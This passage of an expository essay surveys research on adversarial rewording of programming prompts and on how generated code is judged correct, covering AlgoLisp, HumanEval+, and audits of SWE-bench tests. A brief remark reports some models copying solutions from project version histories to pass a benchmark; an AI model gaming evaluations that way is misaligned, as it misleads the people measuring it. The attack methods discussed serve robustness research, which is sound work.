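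The computation that attacks require is a weaker explanation. Wang and colleagues name it as one of their reasons for leaving out attacks with model feedback, and writing and running a program does take longer than returning a label. Paul and colleagues report that BASFuzz, a recent attack on language models that perform ordinary text tasks, needs between 148 and 286 queries, and between 284 and 553 seconds, to find one adversarial example. At that speed, attacking all 164 HumanEval tasks would take between 13 and 25 hours for each model. Generating and testing whole programs would add to this, as would repeated sampling to check that failures aren't due to chance. These demands would discourage a small research group from testing many models, but they would hardly have stopped a large company from testing one.

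Attackers' motives probably mattered too, though this is again an inference. Du and colleagues warn that an attacker could disguise a vulnerable program so that a detector labels it safe. A programmer who wants to stay anonymous has reason to mislead a model that identifies authors, and Chen and colleagues' 2024 review describes such an attack that succeeded 99% of the time. But the person who types a request into a code generator normally wants a correct program and gains nothing from rewording the request until it fails. An attacker would first have to get some text into another person's prompt. Without an obvious attacker, researchers had more reason to study accidental variation than deliberate attacks.

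### The balance in 2026

In 2025, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* repeated the observation that few of the many existing attacks concern code generation models. New attacks on models that read code continue to appear. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) covers attacks that change a program's structure and the names in it.

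Studies that reword descriptions have become more common, but most don't search for the worst wording. Paul and colleagues discuss ten earlier papers on the robustness of code generation. Judging by their summaries, eight use kinds of change that the experimenters chose in advance, such as synonyms, paraphrases, random capital letters, or translation into another language and back. The systems tested include Codex, GitHub's Copilot assistant, and language models compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

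The ninth paper presents COCO, a method that takes features of the program the model wrote for the original description and adds them to that description. The new prompt thus depends on the model's answer, but as Paul and colleagues describe it, COCO doesn't try one wording after another to find a failure. Only Zhu and Zhang's attack searches this way, using the model's gradients to refine its changes step by step.

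The list is incomplete. It leaves out ReCode, for example, which would add another study to the larger group, and Paul and colleagues may have missed other papers. But many papers would have to be missing for the two kinds of research to be about equal in size.

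## Rewording a task without changing it

Researchers who reword task descriptions with synonyms borrowed the method from attacks on text classifiers, but a synonym is more likely to change the correct answer for a task description than for a film review. A sentiment classifier only has to tell praise from criticism, and many words in a review contribute to its tone, so "A warm, comical film with a shrewd script" is still praise despite the odd English. A program can depend on a single word, such as "ascending" in a request to sort numbers. Polosukhin and Skidanov (2018) write in *Neural Program Search* that program synthesis from descriptions had found little practical use partly because natural language is very ambiguous, while the requirements for a program are very strict.

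Programming also gives everyday words special meanings. A string, for example, is a piece of text. General-purpose sources of synonyms mostly reflect the everyday senses. Wang and colleagues took their synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Substitution changed one of their tasks from "find all words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" to "find all words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". "Chain" can replace "string" in "a string of events", but programmers don't call a piece of text a chain. "Equal" also distorts the task, because it suggests exactly four characters where "at least" allows more.

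Paul and colleagues took replacement words from GloVe, a set of word vectors based on how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. Their example is "Write a Java program to replace a specified character with another character". The second-nearest neighbour of "character" in GloVe is "protagonist", so one paraphrase includes "replace a specified protagonist while another character". The second-nearest neighbour of "write" is "read", which is closer to an opposite than a synonym, and the third-nearest neighbour of "program" is "funding".

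The "protagonist" sentence is clearly not a sensible request, but a flaw in a fluent paraphrase can be harder to notice. Another version in the same set changes "a specified character" to "one specified character". That is good English, but a programmer might now wonder whether to replace every occurrence of the character or just one.

Paul and colleagues deliberately kept ill-fitting words in their paraphrases, because users make such mistakes too and a robust model should cope with them. This is reasonable, but it makes failures harder to interpret. They record a failure when the program for the paraphrase behaves differently from the program for the original description. So if a paraphrase changes the task, they record a failure even when the model follows it correctly.

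### Protecting the meaning

A common safeguard is to protect certain words from changes. Wang and colleagues parse the prompt and the reference solution to find the names of functions, variables and types, and leave these unchanged in the description. Otherwise, randomly capitalizing a letter could turn the variable `a` into `A`, which is a different variable in Python. The filter did not protect "string", probably because it covers only names that occur in the code, where the Python type is written `str`.

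When Anand and colleagues generated extra training data, they protected about 10% of their vocabulary from automatic replacement, including "sum", "maximum", "prime" and "last", but the list was still too short. One task was to "find if a reads the same from both ends", meaning whether the array a is a palindrome. The automatic edit replaced "same" with "integers", so the description no longer specified a palindrome.

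Experimenters can also require a minimum similarity between the original and the replacement, as TextFooler does. According to Paul and colleagues, the 2022 study of assembly code by Liguori and colleagues accepted a synonym only if it was the same part of speech and had a similarity score of at least 0.85. Such thresholds work better for sentiment classification than for program specifications. "Increasing" and "decreasing" occur in much the same contexts, so a measure based on context can rate them as similar even though they call for opposite programs.

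People are better at noticing such differences. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) used only synonyms that leave the specification unchanged, such as "increasing order" for "ascending order" and "output" for "print". They worked with 40 introductory problems, few enough to choose the synonyms carefully. Wang and colleagues made their changes automatically on a much larger scale and asked people to check a sample afterwards.

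Examples in a prompt make it more likely that the prompt still describes the original task when a bad synonym gets through. Wang and colleagues alter only the sentences of a docstring and leave its sample inputs and outputs unchanged. A reader who sees that `"PYTHon"` should become `"PYTH"` can work out the task even if the sentence describing it is badly garbled. The examples also narrow what the experiment measures, because a user who types a single sentence gives the model no examples.

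### Changes that require a different program

All these safeguards are meant to ensure that the original program is still correct after the rewording. Anand and colleagues call this kind of rewording a program-invariance change. They also tested program-directional changes, which make the original program wrong, so the model has to write a different one.

Unlike in the usual test, the model's output should change after a directional change to the description. Shirafuji and colleagues, for example, changed descriptions that asked for numbers in ascending order to ask for descending order. A model that wrote a correct program for the original description fails if it writes the same program for the new one. The classifier definition of an adversarial example, M(x) ≠ M(x′), doesn't cover this failure because the output hasn't changed.

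Tests of this kind can expose a weakness that substituting synonyms does not reveal. Shirafuji and colleagues suspected that models were using a few key terms to retrieve the program for the most similar problem in their training data, instead of interpreting the description. A model that produced a memorised ascending sort whenever the prompt mentioned sorting would appear robust to synonyms but would fail when asked for descending order.

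Some of their changes were less common than reversing a sort. They replaced the task of checking whether a circle lies inside a rectangle with the slightly harder one of checking whether a rectangle lies inside a circle. They also replaced the messages a program had to print with random strings of letters and digits, so that a memorised message would be wrong. They mainly wanted to see whether the model would adapt its program to the new request, and didn't require the new program to be correct.

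Directional tests take more work to prepare because the stored answers no longer apply. Reversing the expected output of a sorting task is easy, but the rectangle task needs a new answer for every test.

Whether a change is directional can also depend on how the tests run the program. In one experiment, Shirafuji and colleagues shuffled the variable names in a description, for example by using W for the height and H for the width. Their tests feed values to a program and check what it prints, so the original program is still correct, although Codex solved significantly fewer problems when they randomised the names. In the dataset that Anand and colleagues used, the program must use a particular name for each input, so a program that refers to `a` fails if the description now calls the input `b`.

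### The AlgoLisp experiment

That dataset was AlgoLisp, which Polosukhin and Skidanov had built from several dozen homework assignments for basic computer science courses. They turned parts of each assignment into variables, so that "even" in "find all even elements in an array" could become "odd", "prime" or "negative". Then they combined the assignments at random. For example, combining "find all even elements in an array" with "sort an array" gives a request for all the even elements in sorted order.

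The descriptions are between 8 and 164 tokens long. In *Ain't Nobody Got Time For Coding* (2018), Bednarek, Piaskowski and Krawiec observe that their vocabulary is closely tied to programming and includes words rare in everyday language, such as "inclusive" and "incremented".

The programs are in a small language modelled on Lisp, which puts each operation in brackets with its name first. `(strlen a)` gives the length of the string a. The following program returns the odd elements of an array in reverse order:

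```
(reverse (filter a (lambda1 (== (% arg1 2) 1))))
```

The inner part keeps the elements that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and `reverse` puts them in the opposite order. Every value has a type, so there are far fewer ways to combine operations. A program counts as correct only if it passes all ten of a task's tests.

Anand and colleagues tested SketchAdapt, the best existing system for these tasks. *Learning to Infer Program Sketches* (Nye, Hewitt and colleagues, 2019) introduced the system. SketchAdapt first uses a neural network to write an outline of the program, with gaps where the code is hard to predict. For a request to find the even numbers in a list, the outline might contain the `filter` operation and a gap for the condition. A search procedure then fills the gaps, trying about 3,000 programs per second until one gives the right output for the example inputs or time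 runs out.

They also trained a standard Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and another with an extra gate to filter out irrelevant parts of the description. Both received only the description, without the examples available to SketchAdapt. On unaltered descriptions, both solved slightly more tasks than SketchAdapt.

They then altered descriptions from the test set to produce about 1,000 new ones, divided equally among five classes. Partly automatic tools removed filler words, looked up synonyms in WordNet, or found sentences whose voice could change from active to passive. These three classes are program-invariance changes. The other two, renaming a variable and interchanging two variables, are directional. The table gives the error rates for SketchAdapt and the standard Transformer. The gated Transformer's error rates were within half a percentage point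 of the standard Transformer's in every class.

| Change | Published example | SketchAdapt | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Words removed | "all the numbers" becomes "the numbers" | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Synonym | "what is reverse of" becomes "what equals reverse of" | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| Voice conversion | "given a number a" moves from the beginning to the end | 70.2% | 24.9% |
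| Variable renamed | "the length of a" becomes "the length of b" | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Variables interchanged | d and e trade places | 70.0% | 67.7% |

Removing words and substituting synonyms barely hurt SketchAdapt, raising its error rate by 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. Each class had about 200 descriptions, so half a point is a single description and these increases could be due to chance. Synonyms affected the Transformer somewhat more. Anand and colleagues replaced only one word per description, because replacing more introduced words outside the models' vocabulary and made the grammar worse. The low error rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle heavier rewording.

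Individual failures could still be severe. When the word "all" was removed from a request to multiply all the numbers from 1 to a, a model wrote `(* a 1)`, which multiplies a by 1. When "equals" replaced "is" in a request for reversed odd numbers, the output used `reduce`, which combines the elements of an array, instead of `reverse`.

Voice conversion was the only invariance class that caused large losses. Anand and colleagues explain that sentences in AlgoLisp are generally active, so the models fail when a sentence becomes passive. But their published example contains no passive and only reorders the clauses, changing "Given a number a, your task is to compute a factorial" to "Your task is to compute a factorial, given a number a". Voice conversion also changed the descriptions much more than the other classes did. It took an average of 16.5 word edits, more than half the length of the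 description, compared with 4.6 for removed words and one for synonyms. The high error rate could be due to the passive voice, the unfamiliar order or the amount of change.

SketchAdapt did much worse here than the Transformers, even though it had examples to check its programs against. A likely reason is that examples help only when the outline is nearly right. As Nye and colleagues explain, the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so the search can't make up for an outline that leaves out or misplaces most of the program.

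Most of the remaining errors came from the two directional classes. In the published example of a renamed variable, the model gave the same answer as before, `(strlen a)`, although the string in the description was now named b. Anand and colleagues found that when two variables were swapped, the model wrote its program as if they had not been.

These failures are narrower than the term "program-directional" suggests. When a string is called b instead of a, `(strlen b)` does the same thing `(strlen a)` did. Neither class asks for a different operation, whereas Shirafuji and colleagues did ask for one when they reversed the order of a sort. The results show that the models were bad at keeping track of names, but they don't show that the models would have ignored a request for a different calculation.

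In the published example of interchanged variables, the original description asks for the part of an array that starts at position b and ends at the product of c and d, but the program listed as the original output starts at d and ends at the product of c and b. Either this is a misprint or the program was already wrong before the variables were swapped. The error rates may include other outputs that were already wrong, since Anand and colleagues don't report limiting the test to descriptions the models had handled correctly.

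Their formal definition of an adversarial description also doesn't match what they measured. If P is the program written for the altered description, the definition requires

P(input k) ≠ output k for every test k

An attack succeeds only if the program fails all ten tests, whereas the accuracy measure counts a program as wrong if it fails even one. A program that fails nine tests and passes one therefore counts as an error but not as a successful attack. The difference matters most for tasks with a yes-or-no answer, where a wrong program will often pass a few tests by luck. The error rates are unaffected because they come from the accuracy measure.

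There is little evidence that the altered descriptions were good enough to use. Two undergraduates with programming experience rated 50 of them and the 50 originals from 1 to 5 for grammar and for resemblance to other AlgoLisp descriptions. The average fell from 4.10 to 3.73 for grammar and from 3.94 to 3.71 for resemblance. Anand and colleagues convert these differences into "confusion" scores of over 90%, which they take as a sign that the students found it hard to tell the two versions apart. But they calculate each score by dividing the difference by 5 and subtracting the result from 1, so even a drop of a full point would give 80%. More importantly, the students didn't rate whether the altered descriptions still specified the same programs.

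An automatic measure of similarity couldn't have settled that question either. Anand and colleagues also compared the descriptions' sentence vectors, and no similarity threshold could reliably separate the invariance changes from the directional ones in their data. The average distance from the original was 0.044 for removing words, which leaves the program unchanged, and 0.043 for interchanging variables, which requires a new one. Renaming variables also requires a new program, but its average distance was only 0.005, the smallest of all.

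### Training on altered descriptions

Anand and colleagues blame the errors on bias in the synthetic data. The descriptions in AlgoLisp use few variable names, few operations and a small vocabulary, and the variables appear in alphabetical order. A model trained on such data can often pick the right variable from its position in the sentence, without learning to match names in the description to names in the program. Interchanging two variables breaks the alphabetical order, which is consistent with the high error rates in that class.

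To reduce this bias, they built a larger training set called AlgoLisp++. They randomly deleted, inserted or substituted about a tenth of the words in some descriptions, using BERT to suggest the new words. They translated others into German and back. In a smaller number, they found the word to which the first layer of a Transformer gave the most weight and replaced it with a random one. The training set grew from 79,214 to 142,644 descriptions, and its vocabulary from 292 to 3,152 words. (These totals imply 63,430 new descriptions, although the text of the paper gives 89,214.)

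Retraining on this set cut SketchAdapt's error on voice conversion from 70.2% to 19.6%. It helped much less with renamed variables, where the error fell from 48.0% to 41.5%, and hardly at all with interchanged ones, where it fell from 70.0% to 67.9%. The three systems also lost some general accuracy. SketchAdapt fell from 95.8% to 94.4%, and the standard Transformer from 96.8% to 94.3%.

The method of augmentation may explain this uneven result. In the published example of translation into German and back, the phrase "given arrays of numbers a and b" moves from the beginning of the description to the end, the same reordering as in the example of voice conversion. SketchAdapt may therefore have improved because it had seen descriptions in this order, not because it became more robust to rewording in general.

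Familiarity can't be the full explanation, because the standard Transformer trained on the same descriptions and its error on voice conversion fell only from 24.9% to 24.4%. After retraining, all three systems failed on between 19% and 25% of the voice-converted descriptions. Some of these descriptions may have been too garbled for any system to solve, but nobody checked whether they were.

The poor result for interchanged variables is less surprising. The experimenters paired every description they added to the training set with the program for the original description. The extra data therefore taught the models to write the same program when the wording changes, even though a directional change requires a different program. To teach a model to follow interchanged variables, the experimenters would have had to change the variables in the program too. That would be easy to automate for names,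 but changing "even" to "odd" would require a new condition.

The experiment used small models trained on artificial English, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to today's code generators. But it does show that robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. SketchAdapt's average error over the five classes fell from 39.7% to 27.4% after retraining, but that average hides the fact that more than four-fifths of the improvement came from voice conversion.

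### Descriptions that were unclear from the start

A test that rewords task descriptions assumes that each original description has one correct reading. Polosukhin and Skidanov designed their tasks so that every input has only one correct output, but tasks written by hand don't always meet this standard. *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) describes two HumanEval problems whose wording was too unclear for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

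Problem 145 is to sort a list of numbers by the sum of their digits. The description doesn't explain how to treat the minus sign of a negative number. A programmer could reasonably ignore it, apply it to the whole sum, or apply it to the first digit only. Sorting the list [1, 11, −12] from the smallest sum to the largest, and leaving ties in their original order, gives a different result each time:

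| Treatment of the minus sign | Digit sum of −12 | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 + 2 = 3 | [1, 11, −12] |
| Apply it to the whole sum | −(1 + 2) = −3 | [−12, 1, 11] |
| Apply it to the first digit | −1 + 2 = 1 | [1, −12, 11] |

All three programs fit a description that doesn't mention the sign, but a test with a stored answer for this list would accept only one of them.

In this experiment, GPT-4o had to draft a plan and check it against the visible tests before writing any code. It kept sorting the first test's input incorrectly until it reached the limit on attempts. It solved the problem when the researchers added a detailed explanation of how to handle positive and negative numbers. The model could not work out the missing rule from the visible test alone, so sample inputs and outputs can't always make up for an unclear sentence.

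Problem 132, which concerns nested brackets, was harder to repair. Its description doesn't make clear what counts as a valid subsequence of brackets or what it means for one to be nested. The researchers had GPT-4o write a new description from the reference solution, but it was still unclear and led to various wrong programs. They concluded that some problems are inherently difficult to describe accurately in natural language.

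Unclear tasks can distort a robustness test even when the model solves the original. If its program happens to follow the interpretation behind the stored answers, the experimenter counts the task as solved and starts rewording it. A paraphrase may then lead the model to another interpretation, and the tests will record a failure even though the new program fits the description equally well. Two problems out of 164 don't show how often this happens, and others may have gone unnoticed because the model guessed correctly. The usual test doesn't let the model ask what to do with the minus sign, as a human programmer could.

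## Deciding whether a generated program is wrong

An experimenter can compare a classifier's output with one stored label, but a programming task has many correct answers. Each of these function bodies, for example, solves the `test_distinct` task of checking a list for repeated numbers:

```python
# Program A
return len(set(data)) == len(data)

# Program B
if len(data) == len(set(data)):
    return True
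return False

# Program C
return all(data.count(x) == 1 for x in data)
```

InCoder wrote Program A for the original description. Program B is the sample solution from *Python*, a page on the programming-exercise website w3resource. Program C counts how often each number occurs and checks that every count is 1. There are infinitely many correct programs, since a programmer can always add another step that doesn't change the result, such as adding zero to a length.

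### Why no general check for equivalence exists

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they return the same output for every permitted input. With an automatic check for equivalence, an experimenter could compare every generated program with a single correct program for each task. But Paul and colleagues point out that functional equivalence is not computable in general.

The reason is a short argument. Take any program `q` that needs no input and never raises an error, and write two functions around it:

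```python
def f(x):
    q()
    return 0

def g(x):
    return 0
```

If `q` eventually stops, `f` and `g` both return 0 for every input, so they are equivalent. If `q` runs forever, `f` never returns, so they are not equivalent. A checker that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any program ever stops. No procedure can do that, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

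This rules out a single method that works for all pairs of programs, but people can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent. Programs A and B, for instance, plainly make the same comparison. But a robustness experiment can produce thousands of programs, too many for people to write a proof for each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* describes formal verification as ideal but too difficult to automate for arbitrary tasks.

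### One operator that reverses every answer

Comparing the text of two programs is much easier, but it can be badly misleading. After Wang and colleagues paraphrased the `test_distinct` description, InCoder wrote a wrong program that differs from Program A only in using `!=` instead of `==`.

The w3resource exercise helps to confirm that the clumsy description, which ends in a stray "not", was the original and the fluent one was the paraphrase. The exercise has the same function name, the same first list and almost the same wording as the clumsy description. InCoder handled the stray "not" correctly and made its mistake, the `!=`, when the paraphrase removed the word. If the clumsy description had been the paraphrase, the stray "not" might have explained the mistake.

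BLEU, the text-similarity score used in several attacks on code models, ranks this wrong program above both of the correct alternatives. To calculate it, one takes every run of one, two, three and four tokens in the new program and finds the share of each length that also occurs in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by 100. (BLEU also penalises outputs shorter than the reference, but none of these programs is shorter.) The following figures use Program A as the reference and treat each name, number, bracket, operator and punctuation mark as one token:

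| Program | Correct? | Single tokens shared with A | Pairs of tokens shared with A | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with `!=` | no | 12 of 13 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 76 |
| B | yes | 13 of 18 (72%) | 11 of 17 (65%) | 57 |
| C | yes | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0 |

Program C scores 0 because it shares no three-token sequence with A. Some versions of BLEU replace such zeros with small numbers, but the three programs would still rank in the same order.

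Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for the programs that Codex wrote for HumanEval, and compared correct and incorrect programs for the same problem. The scores overlapped considerably, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. A model with a higher average BLEU score therefore doesn't necessarily write more programs that work.

Measures of a program's structure have a milder form of this weakness. For each task, Paul and colleagues took the programs a model generated from the last paraphrase it handled successfully and the first one on which it failed. They counted the edits needed to turn each program into the reference solution, using diagrams of the programs' syntax, data flow and dependencies. On average, the failing program was much further from the reference solution than the successful one, but in some cases it was closer. Structural distance can therefore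 describe a trend across many programs but can't settle whether a particular program is wrong.

This matters for attacks that use similarity as the test of success. According to Paul and colleagues, Zhu and Zhang's white-box attack on GPT-2 used the BLEU score between the programs generated from the original and altered descriptions to determine when to stop. Depending on the threshold, an attack with such a rule could count Program C as a success and miss the program with `!=`.

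### Running programs on a limited set of inputs

Unit tests check a program on only a few of its permitted inputs. Chen and colleagues defend this compromise on the grounds that programmers judge each other's code the same way. In test-driven development, for example, programmers turn the requirements into tests before writing the program, which is finished when it passes them. Unlike reading a text classifier's label, running a generated program might damage the computer or send data elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore built a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a program's access to the machine and the network.

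Tests can accept an incorrect program or reject a correct one. Both errors are common in well-known benchmarks, and they affect robustness figures differently.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval originally had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. One problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the common elements and then converted the result into a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The elements happened to come out in the right order for all the original test inputs, so the program passed. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

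*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a system for finding inputs like this automatically. It first gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asks for new ones likely to expose errors. This produces about 30 inputs per problem. EvalPlus then makes small changes to them according to their type, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or removing part of a string, until it has about 1,000 more.

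The function may not be meant to handle some of these new inputs, such as a negative number where the task assumes a positive one. The researchers therefore wrote explicit conditions for 83 of the 164 problems, and EvalPlus discards any input that violates them. It runs the reference solution to get the expected answers, so nobody has to work them out by hand.

The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on HumanEval+. The extra tests also changed the ranking of models. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 73.2% and beat another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, which scored 71.3%. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT scored 63.4%, behind both WizardCoder-CodeLlama (64.6%) and Phind-CodeLlama (67.1%). These models date from 2023, but later studies that use the original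 HumanEval tests have the same gaps in their testing.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When the researchers picked about 11 tests per problem that together ran every branch of the reference solution, such as both sides of each if-statement, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. When they instead picked about 14 tests that had exposed wrong programs written by other models, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its result on the full set. Tests that run every branch of a correct program evidently do little to reveal the mistakes in programs that models write.

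Taking the expected answers from a reference solution works only if that solution is correct. The researchers found defects in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999, because a missing pair of brackets made it apply the 30-day limit to every month. The original tests had not revealed this. The researchers rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them for HumanEval+.

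Weak tests can make a model look either more or less robust than it is. Suppose a model writes correct programs for 60 of 100 tasks, and rewording the tasks makes it fail 6 of those 60. The true attack success rate is 6/60, or 10%. If the tests accept half of all wrong programs, they miss 3 of the 6 real failures and count as solved 20 of the 40 tasks the model got wrong from the start.

The measured failure rate depends on what the model writes for those 20 tasks after the rewording. If it writes the same wrong programs, they pass again, and the experimenter finds 3 failures in 80 tasks, or about 4%. If it writes new wrong programs, the tests reject half of them, and the experimenter finds 13 failures, or about 16%. In 10 of those 13 cases, the program was already wrong before the rewording.

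### Tests that reject correct programs

The opposite error has become more prominent as benchmarks have moved from short exercises to real software projects. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses issues (bug reports or feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. It passes only if previously failing tests, which it can't see, now succeed and existing functions still work.

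SWE-bench checks a generated fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution, so a different fix may fail even if it does everything the issue asks for. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 for a new version called SWE-bench Verified.

Many faulty tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138:

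- In 35.5%, the tests required details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. Any solution that used another name failed before the tests could even run.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The model saw the description of only one of them but had to pass the tests for all three.
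- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI chose to audit problems on which a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. How many of the 362 unaudited problems are faulty is unknown.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly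 narrow tests. OpenAI's criterion is broader, since it also covers tests that are too easy to pass.

SWE-bench Pro has both kinds of error. Besides overly strict tests, the engineers found tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

OpenAI also reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may pass them because the tests are weak, or because it guessed a hidden requirement or had memorized the answer. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for, and in its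 written reasoning the model correctly recalled that Django had added it in version 4.1. A model can also look up an answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

Overly strict tests generally make a model look less robust. In the earlier example, a model solves 60 tasks and rewording breaks 10% of them. If the tests reject a third of all correct programs, they accept 40 of the 60 original programs, so the experimenter starts from 40 tasks. Rewording breaks 4 of these. If the tests also reject a third of the 36 programs that are still correct, they add 12 false failures. The measured attack success rate is then 16/40, or 40%, four times the true rate.

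The distortion disappears if the strict tests always reject correct programs for the same tasks, because those tasks then never enter the experiment, and the result is 4/40, or 10%. It occurs when a program passes at first because it happens to match an unstated detail. A model may reproduce such a detail from its training data when given the familiar wording of a public issue but not when given a paraphrase. The resulting test failure would look like a misinterpretation of the paraphrase, even if the new program did exactly what was asked.

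### Testing two programs against each other

Paul and colleagues use a stricter check that doesn't depend on stored tests. They give the model the original description and a paraphrase, which produces two programs, P and P′. A tool called EvoSuite then generates test inputs from the code of each program. The experimenters run both programs on all of these inputs and record a failure if the outputs differ even once:

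P(d) ≠ P′(d) for some d in TS(P) ∪ TS(P′)

TS(P) and TS(P′) are the two sets of inputs, and the symbol ∪ means that the check uses both together.

Inputs generated from P are good at revealing something that P does and P′ leaves out. Paul and colleagues call this an omission error. They are less good at revealing a commission error, which is something unwanted that P′ does in addition. Suppose P is Program A, and P′ is the same except for an extra rule:

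```python
if len(data) > 100:
    return False
return len(set(data)) == len(data)
```

Program A treats all lists alike, so nothing in its code would lead a test generator to try a list of more than 100 numbers. The extra rule in P′ can lead the generator to try one, because that line runs only on such a list. If all the numbers in the list differ, A returns True and P′ returns False.

According to Paul and colleagues, other research on code generation uses only tests for the reference program, so it can miss commission errors. Generating tests in both directions should catch more wrong programs, but it is slow. On average, the model took about 18 seconds to write a program, while generating the test inputs took 320 seconds and running the programs took 16, so the check accounted for about 95% of the time.

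Unlike a unit test, the two-way check also measures whether the model's programs behave consistently, which matches correctness only when P is correct. In the formal definition, P is the model's own program for the original description, so it may be wrong. The check records a failure if P is wrong and the paraphrase leads to a correct program, because the two programs differ, and a success if both contain the same mistake. The tasks came from *ScenEval* (2024), a benchmark that can store several reference solutions for each task, so an experimenter could check P against one of them first.

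A check can also reject a reasonable program when the task description is unclear. In the digit-sum task from HumanEval, the two-way check would record a failure as soon as it generated a list on which two reasonable treatments of the minus sign gave different results. The input conditions in EvalPlus exclude inputs that a function doesn't have to handle, but they can't help when a function has to accept negative numbers and the description doesn't explain how to treat them. Generating more inputs therefore reduces the risk of accepting a wrong program but increases the risk of rejecting a reasonable one.

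### Security and other properties that tests miss

A program can pass every test and still be insecure, because tests use inputs that users are likely to enter and attackers look for inputs that nobody considered. Functional correctness technically covers those inputs too, but task descriptions rarely specify how a program should respond to hostile input.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example of a rewording that asked for the same function but affected security. They tested SafeCoder, a method for training models to write secure code, on a 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama. When GPT-4o rewrote a short programming request in the style of a student's question, the model's security rate fell from 89.0% to 86.3% for the class of vulnerability they examined.

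Tessa and colleagues describe this as a minor sensitivity, and the evidence for even a small effect is limited. They report the result for one class of vulnerability and one pair of prompts. The prompts also differed in more than style, because the student's question named a particular Python module to use and the original request did not. The requested function stayed the same, but they measured functional correctness separately, on HumanEval, so the experiment doesn't establish that the insecure programs worked.

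Measuring security and correctness on different tasks can hide serious failures. An empty function, for example, has no vulnerabilities but is useless. Tessa and colleagues cite results in which SVEN, another method for making generated code more secure, had a security rate of 71.91%, but its first attempt was both secure and passed the functional tests only 29.14% of the time.

Security is also harder to check than the output of a function. Researchers usually rely on static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in a program without running it. These tools can disagree about the same code. In one example, the analyser CodeQL reported no vulnerabilities in a program that GPT-4o and another analyser, Bandit, both flagged as vulnerable. Tessa and colleagues agree with Bandit and GPT-4o, and explain that CodeQL failed to track untrusted data through a block of error-handling code. If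 a rewording changes the security rate by less than three percentage points, the choice of analyser could affect the measured rate more than the rewording does.

A robustness test that uses only unit tests will miss any rewording of the prompt that makes the generated program less secure but leaves its functionality intact. It can also miss rewordings that make the program slower, because a slow program may pass every test when the inputs are small, as the three inefficient reference solutions in HumanEval did.

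### Disputed labels and multiple translations

Arguably, none of these problems is specific to code. People disagree about labels too, and an attack can change a text's meaning so much that the stored label no longer applies, as in TextFooler's "sappy motorbike" review. In such cases, the attacker compares the prediction with the wrong answer, as a faulty unit test does with a program's output.

This is a fair objection to the idea that classifiers are easy to evaluate and code generators are not. But a disputed label has only a few possible answers, and several people can vote on which is right, whereas they can't vote on every program that might solve a task. Altering a prompt for a code generator can also change its meaning. Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and altered prompts to five people who knew Python. In 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five judged that the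 meaning was exactly the same. For the other 10%, the stored tests may no longer fit the prompt, however good they are.

Code generation is closer to translation than to text classification, because a task can have many correct programs just as a sentence can have many good translations. Unlike a translation, a program can be tested by running it. Any judge would have to agree that a program fails the `test_distinct` task if it returns False for [1, 5, 7, 9], since those numbers are all different.

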